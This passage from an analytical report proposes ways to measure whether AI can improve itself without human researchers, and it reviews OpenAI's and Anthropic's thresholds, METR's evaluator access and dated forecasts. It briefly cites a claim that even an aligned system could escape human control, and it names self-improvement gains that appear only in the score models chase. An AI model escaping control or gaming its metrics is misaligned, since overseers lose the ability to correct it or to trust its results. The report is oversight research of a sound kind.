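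### Freezing the chips

To measure how much progress is due to AI, a lab could keep chips and staff constant for some of its teams and randomly assign each one either the newest internal model or one from a year ago. The chips that run the AI would have to count towards each team's limit. Otherwise, a team that ran a thousand agents would get extra compute that the experiment didn't account for.

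Suppose that after three months, teams with the new model have made their training methods 20 percent more efficient, while the other teams have managed 10 percent. The new model would then have nearly doubled the pace of improvement. By repeating the trial with each new model, the lab could see whether AI's help grows quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

If progress held steady or sped up while the chips stayed the same, AI that improved itself without human researchers would probably keep accelerating. If progress faded within months, compute would probably be the constraint. Neither result would show whether AI can do the research without people, because every team includes people. The lab would need to add some AI-only teams to test that.

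Of the three tests, this one would slow a lab's progress the least. If AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was, teams without AI would work about 40 percent more slowly. Suppose a tenth of the researchers stopped using AI for three months, and their work simply adds to everyone else's. The company would lose about 4 percent of its progress in that period, or just under four days, far less than the six weeks it has already chosen to wait before its next pre-training run. The loss would be smaller if those researchers could use an older model.

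The trial could understate AI's contribution, since good ideas spread from teams that have the new model to teams that don't. It could also overstate the contribution, because researchers who are used to the new model may be unusually slow without it. Three months may be too short for the easy gains to run out, so to estimate r, a lab would have to keep the number of chips fixed for some teams for much longer.

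### When people stay by choice

If no lab has closed its loop by the end of 2028, that would not necessarily show that AI can't improve itself without human researchers, because safety requirements might be what kept people involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development, and that such requirements slow its releases. People would still do these reviews even if the model could do all the research.

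Companies may soon impose stricter limits. Hours after Amodei published his proposal for a speed limit, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would cap how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. If such plans succeed, human researchers will stay involved in AI development, but that alone won't show whether AI could have improved itself without them.

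A company in a hurry might also make the opposite mistake and remove its researchers. If it kept making progress by buying more chips, it might not notice that the research had got worse.

A lab can avoid both mistakes by measuring whether people's decisions make a difference. The AI would record its own choice before a researcher decides whether to continue an experiment. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 decisions. Where the stakes are low, the lab could choose at random whose decision to follow in those cases and compare the results. If the researchers' choices turn out no better than the AI's, the lab no longer needs researchers for that kind of decision, though it may have other reasons to keep them.

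This test would be fairer than Anthropic's, which used 129 moments that the company had picked because the researcher went wrong. It would still miss the rare decisions that matter most, such as whether to abandon a research programme or go ahead with a frontier training run, because no lab will make those at random.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches one of them, "High", when its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached this level, but the threshold measures help given to human researchers, so reaching it doesn't show that AI can improve itself without them.

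Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes "a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

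A fivefold speed-up doesn't require full automation, though. If people still did a tenth of the work at their old speed and AI did the rest nine times as fast, the whole job would take a fifth of the time. OpenAI could therefore meet the lagging indicator while people still did some of the research, and an AI that improved itself without people, but slowly, would never meet it. The leading indicator is closer to what we want to know, but it concerns one agent's ability, and only a test over successive generations would show whether the agent's improvements last.

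Anthropic's threshold is lower than OpenAI's. Its policy concerns "dramatic acceleration", and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, puts this at a doubling, compared with OpenAI's five times. Crossing Anthropic's threshold would prove even less about whether AI can improve itself without human researchers. METR's estimate doesn't rule out that Anthropic has already crossed it, and people still run the company's research.

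The forum post argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold is too permissive, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI doesn't specify what counts as a generational improvement or how long "several months" is. The system card for GPT-5.5 listed no external evaluators for self-improvement, the only tracked category without any. The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. That threshold is clearer, but METR would first need a better way to measure time horizons, since its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol spanned a very wide range.

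If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt could be short. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where thezvi notes that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI still released them, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The rule's wording may also change, because OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

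### What outsiders can see

In their October paper for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that nobody in the industry systematically reports how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last measure would be the most useful, because a lab whose AI writes nearly all the code but contributes none of the ideas used in the next model is still far from having AI that improves itself without human researchers. It is also the hardest to measure, because a successful idea often has several sources.

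Labs also lack a common measure of progress. OpenAI has suggested combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with other tests, and has published the trend for its own models. But InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from the company's internal code. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It could therefore miss the gains that an AI doing research would find.

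Evaluators who work inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already each given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Around the same time, a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

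Anthropic now says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Such access can make a difference. In May, METR concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. But access depends on company policy, and Mother Jones considers the arrangement much less independent than bank examination. Critics also doubt that METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs.

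Evaluators need to be able to publish their findings as well as get access. In the spring pilot, METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. Anthropic's redactions in November were much heavier, although METR kept the right to disclose them and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. For the three tests, the company and the evaluators should agree on the measure and on what they will publish before anyone knows the result. Publishing a single number, such as how far the AI teams fell behind, would help competitors very little.

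### Forecasts that can fail

Forecasts help to settle the question if they have dates and clear conditions. A recent example comes from the AI Futures Project, whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. All six authors agree. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

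Roughly, an AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is a slightly lower bar than closure, because a company could prefer AI alone to people alone and still do better with both.

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the new dates. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched that figure, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because those histories grow more slowly than most of the others.

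Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its work is automated gives late 2027. Staff reports of their own productivity suggest mid-2028. These methods draw heavily on evidence from one company, so the fact that they roughly agree is less convincing than it looks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the acceleration from all causes were only 1.3 times, in which case AI's share would be even smaller.

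The group's dates have also moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He now expects the harder milestone before then. The group deserves credit for changing its mind in public, but dates that moved this far in a few months could move back.

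Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. With no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's real research tasks is widening. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed. The two sides are therefore mostly looking at different companies, and each could be right about the ones it studies.

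Anthropic's planning is vaguer. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the company's safety plans, according to therandomarchivist. The company called it plausible that, as early as the beginning of 2027, AI could "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, including in AI. Like the thresholds, this statement covers two very different outcomes, and because it only calls them plausible, it would not be proved wrong if neither happened.

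| Forecaster | Forecast | When we can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Full automation by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | Full RSI most likely in 2027; in May, roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028 | End of 2028 |
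| Dario Amodei | Loop closes within "a few years" of January 2026 | No exact date |
| Demis Hassabis | Closure is "an unknown" | No date |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little less likely than not | End of 2027 |

The AI Futures forecast makes an exception for a substantial slowdown, and people may disagree about whether delays like Anthropic's six weeks count as one. A single outcome can't strictly prove Clark's 60 percent estimate wrong, but if AI still isn't improving itself without human researchers in 2029, his estimate will have been less accurate than one of 20 percent.

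### What to watch through 2028

| Point in dispute | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI choose what to research? | AI teams' projects prove as valuable as staffed teams' after six months | AI teams fall further behind each month | A controlled comparison at a lab, possible in 2027 |
| Can AI finish long, messy work alone? | Success on real research tasks catches up with benchmarks | The gap that Naam describes keeps growing | OpenAI's and Google's internal data, if they keep publishing it |
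| Can AI check its own improvements? | Hidden outside tests confirm nearly all the changes that AI accepts | Accepted changes often fail those tests or make models less safe | Embedded evaluators; published self-improvement experiments |
| Do gains last over generations? | A fifth model in a chain still improves, and is a better builder than the first | Gains shrink, or appear only in the score the models chase | Small chains in 2027; frontier chains only if laws and companies allow them |
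| Is AI itself speeding up research? | Randomised trials at several labs show AI more than doubling the pace | Later estimates for Anthropic fall towards 1.3, or other labs show little effect | Repeat studies by METR; trials with newer and older models |
| Would a closed loop keep accelerating without more chips? | Efficiency grows at a steady or rising rate while compute stays fixed | Progress fades within months | Teams whose chips a lab freezes for a year or more |
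| Do labs need people, or only choose to keep them? | Labs need them: people's choices beat the AI's when the two disagree | Labs only choose to keep them: overruling the AI no longer improves results | Logs of decisions, with coin tosses where the stakes are low |
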